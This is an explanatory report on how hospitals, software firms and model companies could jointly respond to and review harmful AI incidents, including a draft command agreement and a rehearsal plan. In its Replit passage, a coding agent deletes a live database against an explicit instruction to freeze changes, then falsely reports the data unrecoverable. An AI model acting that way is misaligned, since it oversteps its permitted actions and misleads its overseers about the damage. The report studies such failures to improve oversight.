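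Air Canada then fought the claim, arguing that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's small claims body, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, said this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. It ruled that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and ordered it to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees. The airline also wanted credit for a C$200 coupon, but there was no evidence that Moffatt had accepted it.

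This is a small-claims decision about a fare. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and the law firm McMillan noted in *A Word of Caution* that it was unclear whether the chatbot used AI. But a patient suing the hospital could make the same basic argument, that she relied on the hospital's own service and had no reason to check it against another page.

Anysphere, which makes the coding assistant Cursor, used an AI bot called "Sam" to answer support emails. In April 2025, customers asked why they kept getting logged out, and the bot cited a login policy that didn't exist. Cofounder Michael Truell responded to complaints on Reddit, writing "Hey! We have no such policy," according to eWeek. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* reports that he later said the company had refunded the developer who raised the issue and now labelled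 AI replies to support emails.

By then, users were reporting that they had cancelled their subscriptions. In *A customer support AI went rogue*, Goldman (2025) thought the response looked too little, too late, and the company did not reply to her request for comment. Truell's correction was clear and specific, but a Reddit post doesn't reach everyone who received an incorrect email, and the hospital couldn't rely on patients to find a correction on social media.

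In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's AI coding agent. The agent deleted a live database with 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles, although he had told it to stop making changes. It also reported that the data couldn't be recovered, but Lemkin restored it himself.

Lemkin described the deletion on X on 18 July. Two days later, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called it "unacceptable" and announced that the company was separating test databases from live ones, Fortune (2025) reported. He also promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem, according to NDTV. Lemkin told Fortune that these were good, important steps, though he still didn't think such tools were ready for many commercial uses.

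Masad could promise a refund without knowing why the model had ignored its instructions. The hospital can also help the patient with her costs before the model company finishes its tests. But the earlier cases involved a fare, some logins and a database that the customer recovered. If thousands of products might be giving dangerous medical advice, the model company has to make a public statement too, because nobody else can warn all its customers.

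### What happens in the joint review

The joint review begins after the companies close the incident. Everyone involved should write down what they remember within three days. The companies can meet within two weeks and finish the review within 60 days, the period the EU's voluntary code gives model companies for a final report. They should act on urgent lessons without waiting for these deadlines.

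The people who did the work should attend the review meeting, including the night manager, a nurse, and engineers from the software firm and the model company. The cloud platform should send someone if it held logs or switched anything off. Lawyers can advise, but a lawyer for one company shouldn't run the meeting. The incident commander shouldn't chair it either, because her decisions are under review. The patient should have a chance to correct the account of what happened to her and to ask questions, whether or not she attends.

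The group first combines the companies' logs into one timeline. Each entry needs to show when the event happened and when each company learned of it. In the patient's case, the assistant sent the bad reply about 25 hours before the hospital heard of it. If the companies disagree about an entry, they should record both versions.

The reviewers then look for causes in each layer, as SaaStr did in its account of the Replit incident. The agent could reach the live database, the platform couldn't enforce a freeze on changes, and the agent lacked access to the documents that explained how to recover data. SaaStr also accepted some of the blame, because it had never imagined that the test and live versions of its app shared a database. It compared the causes with Replit's promised repairs and noticed that a new planning mode still wouldn't enforce a freeze. A joint review should make the same comparison,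 because even a long list of repairs can miss a cause.

Suppose the tests confirm that the assistant became dangerous when the new prompt and the new model worked together. The review might agree on these actions:

| Layer | What went wrong | Action | Owner | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The new version followed the instruction to be brief and left out the warning about clots | Test urgent symptoms before each release | Model company's head of testing | Show the software firm the results of the next test |
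| Prompt | It asked for reassurance, with no exception for urgent symptoms | Require a warning whenever a symptom could be urgent | Software firm's product manager | Replay 300 conversations |
| Release | Nobody tested the new prompt with the new model | Test both together before patients use them | Software firm's head of engineering | Add a known fault and see if the tests catch it |
| Clinical use | No nurse read the reply before the patient did | Have nurses approve replies about urgent symptoms | Hospital's chief nurse | Audit 50 replies a month |
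| Detection | The hospital heard about the reply from an emergency doctor, a day later | Search each day's replies for missed warnings | Software firm's head of support | Plant a bad reply and time the alert |

Each action needs a named person and a deadline, and the companies should meet again after three months to review the results of the checks. A change in a product's documentation can also show that a repair has lasted. Replit now documents separate databases for testing and live use, and for most apps its agent reads live data through a copy it can't change.

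The companies should publish a short report that gives the number of patients affected, the causes, the actions taken and any unfinished work. They can leave out personal details, legal advice and anything that would help an attacker. Other hospitals can learn much more from a specific cause, such as "nobody tested the prompt with the new model", than from a general assurance such as "we take safety seriously".

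### Candour and the fear of a lawsuit

A lawyer may reasonably object to publishing the sentence about testing, because the patient could use it in court. If the sentence made her 10 percentage points more likely to win a $900,000 claim, it would cost the defendant $90,000 on average. If it also had a one in five chance of preventing a similar injury elsewhere, it would save another company $180,000 on average and might spare a patient a clot. Publishing it would be worthwhile overall, but the company publishing it would bear the cost.

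Air Canada's experience suggests that lawyers may sometimes overestimate the legal risk of an admission. The tribunal mentioned the "misleading words" email in its account of the facts but didn't rely on it in its reasons for finding the airline negligent. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's advice, which the airline's own webpage contradicted. If the hospital's patient has the conversation on her phone, refusing to admit that the advice was wrong won't protect anyone for long.

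Admitting that the advice was wrong is also different from admitting legal fault. AVweb's *NTSB Sanctions Boeing For ‘Blatantly’ Violating Terms Of Agreement* reports that the NTSB looks for an accident's probable cause without assessing liability. The companies could similarly limit their review to causes and repairs, and agree not to use each other's contributions in a dispute among themselves. That agreement wouldn't bind the patient, who could still ask a court for the documents.

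### Who should conduct the review

The companies can review the incident themselves, hire an outside investigator or, for some major incidents, leave it to a public board.

| Reviewer | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The companies themselves | They know the systems and can start immediately | They may avoid conclusions that hurt them |
| Outside investigator | Has no product to defend | Depends on the companies for access and payment |
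| Public board | Can criticise a powerful company in public | Can review very few incidents |

An internal review can be frank, but readers cannot easily tell what it leaves out. Microsoft traced the November 2026 failure of its email service to a defect from a July repair, combined with heavy traffic and servers that were already offline. It also admitted that its tests had missed the defect partly because they focused on weaker hardware, according to Hanson (2026), in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*. Rosenzweig (2026), in *Quo iisti CSRB?*, calls the explanations for that month's outages self-serving but accepts that they may be accurate.

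The former US Cyber Safety Review Board shows both the value and the limits of a public board. Its 2024 report blamed the theft of officials' email on a "cascade" of avoidable errors by Microsoft, a conclusion the company would have found hard to publish about itself. But the board could not compel evidence. It completed only three reviews in about three years, and none concerned an accidental outage. Critics also worried about its members' conflicts of interest.

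The board also had little protection from politics. It existed under an executive order. In 2023, the Department of Homeland Security proposed putting it into law in *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board*, but Congress had not done so by January 2025, when the department dismissed all the board's members. The dismissal memo cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*. The dismissals ended an unfinished review of Chinese hacking of US phone networks.

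Two bills would create a successor. Senator Ed Markey's bill, from September 2026, would set up a five-member board that could compel testimony and examine near misses, without assigning legal fault, according to *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026). The bill focuses on hacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, so it probably wouldn't cover bad advice about a clot. The ROOT CAUSE Act, which two House members introduced on 17 November, would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board. Both bills were in committee in November and will lapse if they don't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

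For most incidents, a joint review by the three companies is enough. When someone has died or suffered serious harm, as the patient did, or when the companies can't agree on the cause, they should bring in an outside investigator. Hiring an outsider doesn't guarantee independence, though. Johnson reports that frontier AI companies let groups such as METR and Redwood Research examine their systems, but keep control of the scope, terms and timing of that work.

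The three companies could choose an investigator before an incident and share the cost. Agreeing in advance is much easier than agreeing after an injury, when each company has a reason to object to the others' choice. The contract should guarantee the investigator access to the logs and the right to publish findings without any company's approval. The companies could have ten working days to check a draft for factual errors and private information, and could attach their disagreements to the final report.

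## A command agreement, worked through on one incident

The three companies can agree on who leads, as they do on an investigator, before anyone gets hurt. Hengesbaugh (2026), in *Thought for the week*, writes that few organisations have updated their crisis plans for AI incidents. That is one lawyer's impression, but a page of agreed terms would be an easy place to start.

All three parties would sign the draft below and attach it to the two existing contracts. This would give the hospital group and the model company a direct agreement with each other. A lawyer would need to adapt the draft to national law and to the clauses it overrides, such as the limits on sharing test results.

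### The draft

> 1. **Starting.** Any of us can start a joint response by phone if the assistant has seriously harmed someone or soon could. The caller doesn't need to know the cause.
> 2. **Contacts.** Each of us lists a main contact and a backup, with numbers that a person answers at any hour. Both contacts can order a stop and save logs. We test the numbers every three months.
> 3. **Leader.** The caller leads until the software firm's duty manager joins the call and takes over. If no duty manager joins within 30 minutes, the caller keeps the lead. A leader can hand over to anyone on the call who agrees.
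> 4. **Unified command.** Any of us can move the response to unified command if we disagree about the cause, if our repairs could interfere with each other, or if the work will last more than 12 hours. Each of us then names one commander who can commit our staff and money.
> 5. **Stopping.** Each of us can stop our own part at once, without permission. We choose the narrowest stop that covers everyone at risk and tell the others within ten minutes. Within an hour of the joint call opening, the software firm decides whether to stop the feature for all its customers. If it decides not to, it warns them and tells them how to stop the feature themselves, unless tests suggest that they are safe.
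> 6. **Evidence.** We save logs, prompts, documents and settings before we change them, unless that would delay a stop. We suspend deletion until the joint review ends. We can share test results with each other for this response.
> 7. **Disagreements.** If we can't agree within 15 minutes, the hospital group decides about its patients' care, the software firm about the assistant and the model company about the model. The leader decides anything else. Nobody can make another company restart what it has stopped.
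> 8. **Costs.** We each pay our own staff. After the third day, a company that asks another for specialist help pays the daily rate attached here. It can claim the money back under our main contracts.
> 9. **Fault.** Giving notice, leading, stopping a service or helping a patient is not an admission of fault, and we won't use it as one against each other.
> 10. **Ending.** The response ends when we have tried to reach every affected patient, the hospital's clinicians and the software firm have approved the restart, and the feature has run for three days without the fault returning. The leader confirms this in writing.
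>
> Nothing here delays a warning to patients or a report that the law requires.

### What the companies could choose instead

Five of these terms have an obvious alternative that works less well.

| Term | Main alternative | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Starting | Wait until tests confirm a fault | Tests can take hours, and the leader can close a false alarm |
| Contacts | An email address for formal notices | An email can sit unread overnight |
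| Evidence | Save records when a lawyer asks for them | Routine deletion may happen first |
| Fault | Leave fault out of the agreement | Each legal department may hold back a warning |
| Ending | End when the service is back | The repair may fail with real patients, and some people may still be following bad advice |

Limiting the trigger to attacks and data breaches, as a company used to security contracts might want, would miss most AI incidents. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) describes an analysis of 169 publicly reported incidents between 1988 and 2021, 95% of which involved no attacker. The true share could be lower, since companies may be less likely to disclose attacks than malfunctions, but it would have to be far lower to justify that limit.

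The choice of leader is harder. The main alternative to the software firm is the hospital group, which would suit a fault at one hospital. But if fifty customers had the same fault, each would lead its own response, whereas the software firm can change the assistant for all of them.

Because the firm may want to play down its own mistake, the draft lets the hospital group switch off its own assistant or call for unified command without the firm's consent. It also gives the firm an hour to decide about its other customers, so the firm can't protect itself by putting off the decision.

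Each response starts under a single leader rather than unified command because one of the three commanders may still be asleep in the first half hour, and a single leader can begin without them. Any company can ask to switch to unified command, since a leader who was handling the response badly would be unlikely to propose it. A company might misuse this right to slow the response, but the stops would stay in force while the commanders talked.

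The agreement could instead require the leader to approve every stop. That would prevent clumsy stops, such as the model company cutting off every hospital at midnight, but it would also leave patients at risk whenever the leader was slow or wrong. Brennen recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before anyone uses it, because finding the cause of a failure can take weeks. The companies could attach that plan to the agreement as a list of features, naming who can stop each one and which staff would take over its work.

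A majority vote would be a simpler tie-break, but it would let two suppliers outvote a hospital on its own patients' care. A neutral referee would be fairer, if the companies could find one who could be reached at any hour and understand the problem within 15 minutes.

Making the company at fault pay for the whole response would give everyone a reason to argue about the cause on the first call, even though it also sounds fair. DORA, the European Union's technology rules for finance (2022), requires suppliers to help a financial company during an incident either at no extra cost or at a cost agreed beforehand. The draft combines the two options, with free help at first and a listed rate afterwards.

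### An invented case with 51 customers

This case is invented, and its figures replace those used earlier for the thirty hospitals. The hospital group's assistant sends 600 messages an hour, and 0.5% of them, or three an hour, give wrong dosing advice. The software firm has fifty other customers of the same size whose assistants have the same fault at the same rate, so together they send another 150 bad messages an hour.

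Hour 0 is when a hospital pharmacist reads an AI reply telling a patient to take his blood thinner twice a day, although his prescription says once. Without an agreement, the hospital group might spend four hours checking the reply before telling the software firm. The firm might then spend four hours checking its prompt, and the model company four more testing its model. Each would have acted reasonably, but the fault would not end everywhere until hour 12.

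| Response | Bad messages at the hospital group | Bad messages at the other fifty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company finishes its own checks; the fault ends at hour 12 | 36 | 1,800 | 1,836 |
| Hospital group stops at 30 minutes; the others stop at hour 12 | 1.5 | 1,800 | 1,801.5 |
| Hospital group stops at 30 minutes; the others stop at hour 3 | 1.5 | 450 | 451.5 |
| Hospital group stops at 30 minutes; the others stop at 90 minutes | 1.5 | 225 | 226.5 |

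These are averages, so the hospital group might send no bad messages in the first half hour, or four. The local stop prevents 96% of the later bad messages at the hospital group but less than 2% of the total. Bringing the general stop forward from 3 hours to 90 minutes prevents another 225 bad messages, more than six times as many as the local stop.

Under the agreement, the pharmacist phones the software firm at minute 15, while a colleague looks for the one administrator who can use the hospital's switch. At minute 30, the hospital group blocks dosing questions and the joint call opens. The firm's duty manager takes over as leader. She asks an engineer to save the current prompt, then run 60 dosing questions on test copies of the assistant with other customers' settings. A pharmacist grades the answers in half an hour and finds three wrong. At minute 90, the firm blocks dosing questions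 for its other 50 customers.

The model company then blames a prompt that the firm changed on Monday, while the firm blames Tuesday's model update. The hospital group calls for unified command at hour 2. The argument lasts until the evening, but the assistant gives no new dosing advice in the meantime. The next morning the firm wants to restart, but the hospital's chief pharmacist wants to see more tests. Under the seventh term, dosing questions stay off at the hospital group until she is satisfied.

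If the fault had run for two days before the pharmacist noticed it, the 51 customers would already have sent about 7,300 bad messages, and someone would have to find the patients who received them.

### When a false alarm changes the decision

At minute 90, the software firm could also wait until hour 3 for better tests. The right choice depends on how likely the fault is to affect the other customers and how much harm an unnecessary stop would do.

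Suppose one message in ten is about doses, so each customer gets 60 dosing questions an hour. If a nurse takes six minutes to answer each one, each customer needs six nurses, who cost $300 an hour in total at $50 each. Stopping the AI's answers to dosing questions 90 minutes earlier at fifty customers therefore costs $22,500, whether or not the fault is real.

If the fault is real, the earlier stop prevents 225 bad messages. Suppose one in a hundred of these would have caused an injury costing $50,000, which makes the average cost of a bad message $500. Preventing 225 of them is then worth $112,500. The earlier stop is worthwhile if

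probability that the fault is real × $112,500 > $22,500,

which means a probability above 20%. At exactly 20%, the firm would have four false alarms for each real one and would break even.

The answer changes if the firm can't turn off dosing questions without shutting down the whole assistant. A full shutdown means finding nurses to handle 600 messages an hour at every customer, which raises the cost to $225,000.

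| What the firm can stop | Cost of stopping 90 minutes earlier | Probability needed if 1 in 100 bad messages injures someone | Probability needed if 1 in 10 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dosing questions | $22,500 | 20% | 2% |
| The whole assistant | $225,000 | None is high enough | 20% |

At the lower injury rate, shutting down the whole assistant early costs more than it saves, even if the fault is certain. The firm would do better to warn its customers and let each one decide how to respond, perhaps by having nurses check replies about doses. The *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), from Japan's AI Safety Institute, describes a similar problem, in which operators who can control a system but can't see the cause of a fault tend to take excessive measures and may suspend the whole system. A separate switch for dosing questions would save the firm's customers $202,500 in a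 false alarm of this size, which would probably cover the cost of building it.

Quick tests can also settle the matter before minute 90. In this case, 5% of dosing replies are wrong, so 60 test questions have about a 5% chance of producing no errors. If the firm initially saw a 50% chance that the fault affected other customers, 60 correct answers would lower that to about 4%. It could then reasonably wait, at least with the lower injury rate. This works only if the test questions resemble those patients ask.

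The threshold for the hospital group to stop its own use is also 20%, because the harms and benefits of stopping both shrink to one customer's share. But its pharmacist has already seen a wrong reply, whereas the danger to the other fifty customers is still a guess, since the cause might be a dosing leaflet that only this hospital uses. This difference is a good reason to let the hospital group stop at once and give the firm an hour to test.

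These calculations leave out the risk that people start ignoring the alarms. UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, asked regulators to set the thresholds for incident notices from important suppliers so as to avoid "alert fatigue". The firm could also test its estimates by counting false alarms. If 19 of 20 general stops were unnecessary, the real probability would be 5%, and at the lower injury rate the firm should test more before it stops everyone.

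### What published exercises offer

Most published AI incident exercises are tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an invented incident without touching live systems. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has run two with its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership between government and industry. According to CISA, the first, in June 2024, lasted four hours and brought together more than 50 AI experts. Tech Newsday's *Big tech firms and US government join together for first AI attack* reported that the exercise helped CISA find the right people to contact at private companies.

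Scale AI, which hosted the second exercise, says it had more than 90 participants. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the exercise tested a draft playbook with AI companies and with critical infrastructure operators that were adding AI to their systems. Because it included both suppliers and users of AI, it is a closer precedent for the companies in the hospital incident than an exercise among model companies alone.

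Both exercises were about cybersecurity, though, so they offer little help with an accidental wrong dose. CISA's stated objectives were to explore how organisations share information, examine their procedures and find areas for improvement. These are sensible aims for a first attempt, but meeting them wouldn't show whether practice makes a response faster.

Lucas, who took part in the exercise, wrote in *Thoughts* that he found it valuable but thought "information sharing" was too broad a problem to solve. He suggested asking what information each organisation lacks and why another might hesitate to provide it, since the perceived risks of sharing may outweigh the benefits. A rehearsal for the hospital's companies could follow that advice by giving each player one fact that another player needs.

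Gekker and colleagues also recommend exercises that cover both providers and deployers, to expose gaps in existing playbooks and clarify who has the authority to take disruptive steps, such as cutting off access to a model. The draft agreement assigns that authority, and a rehearsal would show whether people remember who has it when an incident happens at 7 p.m.

### A two-hour rehearsal

The companies could rehearse the dosing case one evening, using a test copy of the assistant with a planted fault. A facilitator who knows the cause would privately give each player information.

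| Minute | What the facilitator reveals | Who hears it | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The assistant told a patient to double his blood thinner | Hospital pharmacist | Whether she knows whom to call |
| 15 | The software firm's main contact doesn't answer | Hospital pharmacist | Whether she tries the backup |
| 45 | Another customer complained about a wrong dose two days ago | Software firm's support desk | Whether late information reaches the leader |
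| 60 | Restoring Monday's prompt made the fault disappear | Model company | Whether the companies compare tests before blaming each other |
| 60 | Restoring Tuesday's model made the fault disappear | Software firm | The same |
| 80 | The hospital changed its dosing leaflet last week | Hospital pharmacy | Whether anyone is willing to reopen the question |
| 100 | The firm's sales director wants the feature back by morning | Software firm | Whether the restart rule holds |

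Both test results at minute 60 are correct, because the planted fault occurs only when the new prompt and the new model are used together. Players who argue over which one is right will waste the rest of the evening. The leaflet is harmless, but players have to check it to find that out.

The companies should set numerical targets for the exercise beforehand. The hospital group should stop the feature by minute 30, and the firm should decide about its other customers by minute 90. If the firm decides at minute 110 instead, patients elsewhere would have received another 50 bad messages. At minute 40, the facilitator can ask each player to write down who is in command. Any disagreement counts as a failure, even if the conversation seems to be going well. Afterwards, the engineers should be able to produce the prompt and logs as they were before anyone changed them.

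The companies should sometimes run a version in which the alarm is false. In this version, the patient's doctor had doubled his dose that morning, so the assistant was right and the pharmacist was looking at an old prescription. Players who don't know which version they are in can't earn a good score by stopping everything immediately. The companies should score this version on how long players take to discover the mistake and restart, and on whether they treat the pharmacist decently afterwards.

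In guidance on exercises between suppliers and their customers, the Bank of England (2024) and two other UK financial regulators suggest making a scenario harder by running it on a public holiday, during a major software update, or while false stories spread in the media. Suppliers should alternate between simple and demanding exercises. They must report on each one and tell the regulators within six months of it what changes they have made to their plans. The hospital's companies could adopt the same six-month deadline, and the hospital group could check the changes.

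### Model companies with thousands of customers

The UK expectations apply to "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. Nikhil Rathi, head of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), described the risk of one failure spreading when the same providers serve thousands of firms (International Adviser, *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*). A model company with 5,000 business customers poses the same risk.

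The FCA's *CTPS 5.3 Incident management playbook exercise* (2025) requires a critical third party to hold an exercise with a representative sample of firms, rather than with every customer, within 12 months of its designation and at least every two years after that. The FCA lists the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, along with Oracle's UK company, as designated on 13 July 2026, so their first exercises are due by July 2027. Until then, there will be little evidence of how well the rule works.

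The Treasury has since designated five more companies, including BlackRock and Bloomberg (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the nine designated companies, although a parliamentary report had urged the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*). The regulators also oversee only the services that matter to the whole financial system, so a model that a bank reaches through a designated cloud company may not be covered. The regime doesn't apply to hospitals.

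A model company could still copy the method. Suppose 200 of its 5,000 customers sell products that could seriously injure someone. Ten exercises a year, with ten of those customers at each, would include all 200 in two years, and a standard drill would be enough for the rest. UK Finance welcomed the British exercises but thought the choice of a representative sample needed more work. The likely mistake for a model company is to invite only its largest customers, which have night staff and lawyers, and so learn nothing about a firm with two engineers.

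Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that OpenAI says it already runs preparedness exercises, in which its teams work through a range of scenarios. The wider industry planning Curi describes mainly concerns the political reaction to a catastrophe and focuses on educating members of Congress. Such planning may be useful to the companies, but it won't help a software firm reach the right engineer at night.

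In a real incident, a faulty model update might affect 400 customers at once, and the model company couldn't join 400 separate commands. It would need to run one response, send everyone the same updates and speak privately only to customers with unusual problems.

The Bank of England expects something similar from critical third parties. Each must name at least one collective response framework, which is an arrangement for sharing information with all the affected firms together. General guidance goes to everyone, but advice about one firm's systems can stay confidential. Gekker and colleagues propose a dedicated body for sharing AI security information, modelled on those in finance and healthcare. Such a body could fill this role if it also handled malfunctions.

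Lucas warns that such a group could include an organisation's customers, competitors and suppliers, and finds it hard to imagine one set of sharing rules that would suit them all. The model company could keep the general message very short, with only the details customers need: the affected version, the kind of question that goes wrong and instructions for stopping it. A hospital can act on those details, which are of little use to a competitor.

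### Customers that can't negotiate

A dental practice paying $3,000 a year has no chance of negotiating ten terms with the software firm, but the firm could give every customer the same agreement. It already needs a duty manager for the hospital group, and one set of rules is easier to follow at night than 51. The practice would get a number to call, a switch it can use itself and a warning when another customer finds a fault. It wouldn't have to name three commanders or attend a two-hour rehearsal.

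The Bank of England similarly lets financial firms adjust their part in an exercise to their size and resources, or not take part. Small practices might manage a shorter format, like the 60-minute role-play Brennen describes. They could also buy together. Forty practices would be worth $120,000 a year to the firm, so its lawyers might reply to them.

Legislation can help weaker customers, but they still have to get the required terms into a contract. In June 2025, a company asked EIOPA, the European insurance and pensions regulator, about a critical technology supplier that refused to update their contract to comply with DORA unless the company first bought a "regulatory package" for thousands of euros (*3370*, 2025). The company thought this was an abuse of the supplier's market position. EIOPA rejected the question because it called for advice on one institution's situation. This is only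 the customer's account, but it suggests that a legal right to certain terms may be of little use to a customer that can't afford to change supplier.

The software firm may be just as weak when it negotiates with the model company. If the model company won't sign, the other two can still adopt the agreement without its part. In the invented dosing case, that would make little difference on the first day, because the hospital group made the local stop, the software firm made the general one, and neither used a control that belonged to the model company.

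Later, without the model company's help, the firm might take weeks to find the cause, and patients would have to phone a nurse about their doses until it did. The firm could end the phone calls sooner by keeping a second company's model ready and testing it regularly on the same dosing questions. But it couldn't warn the model company's other customers, whose products might be giving the same advice.
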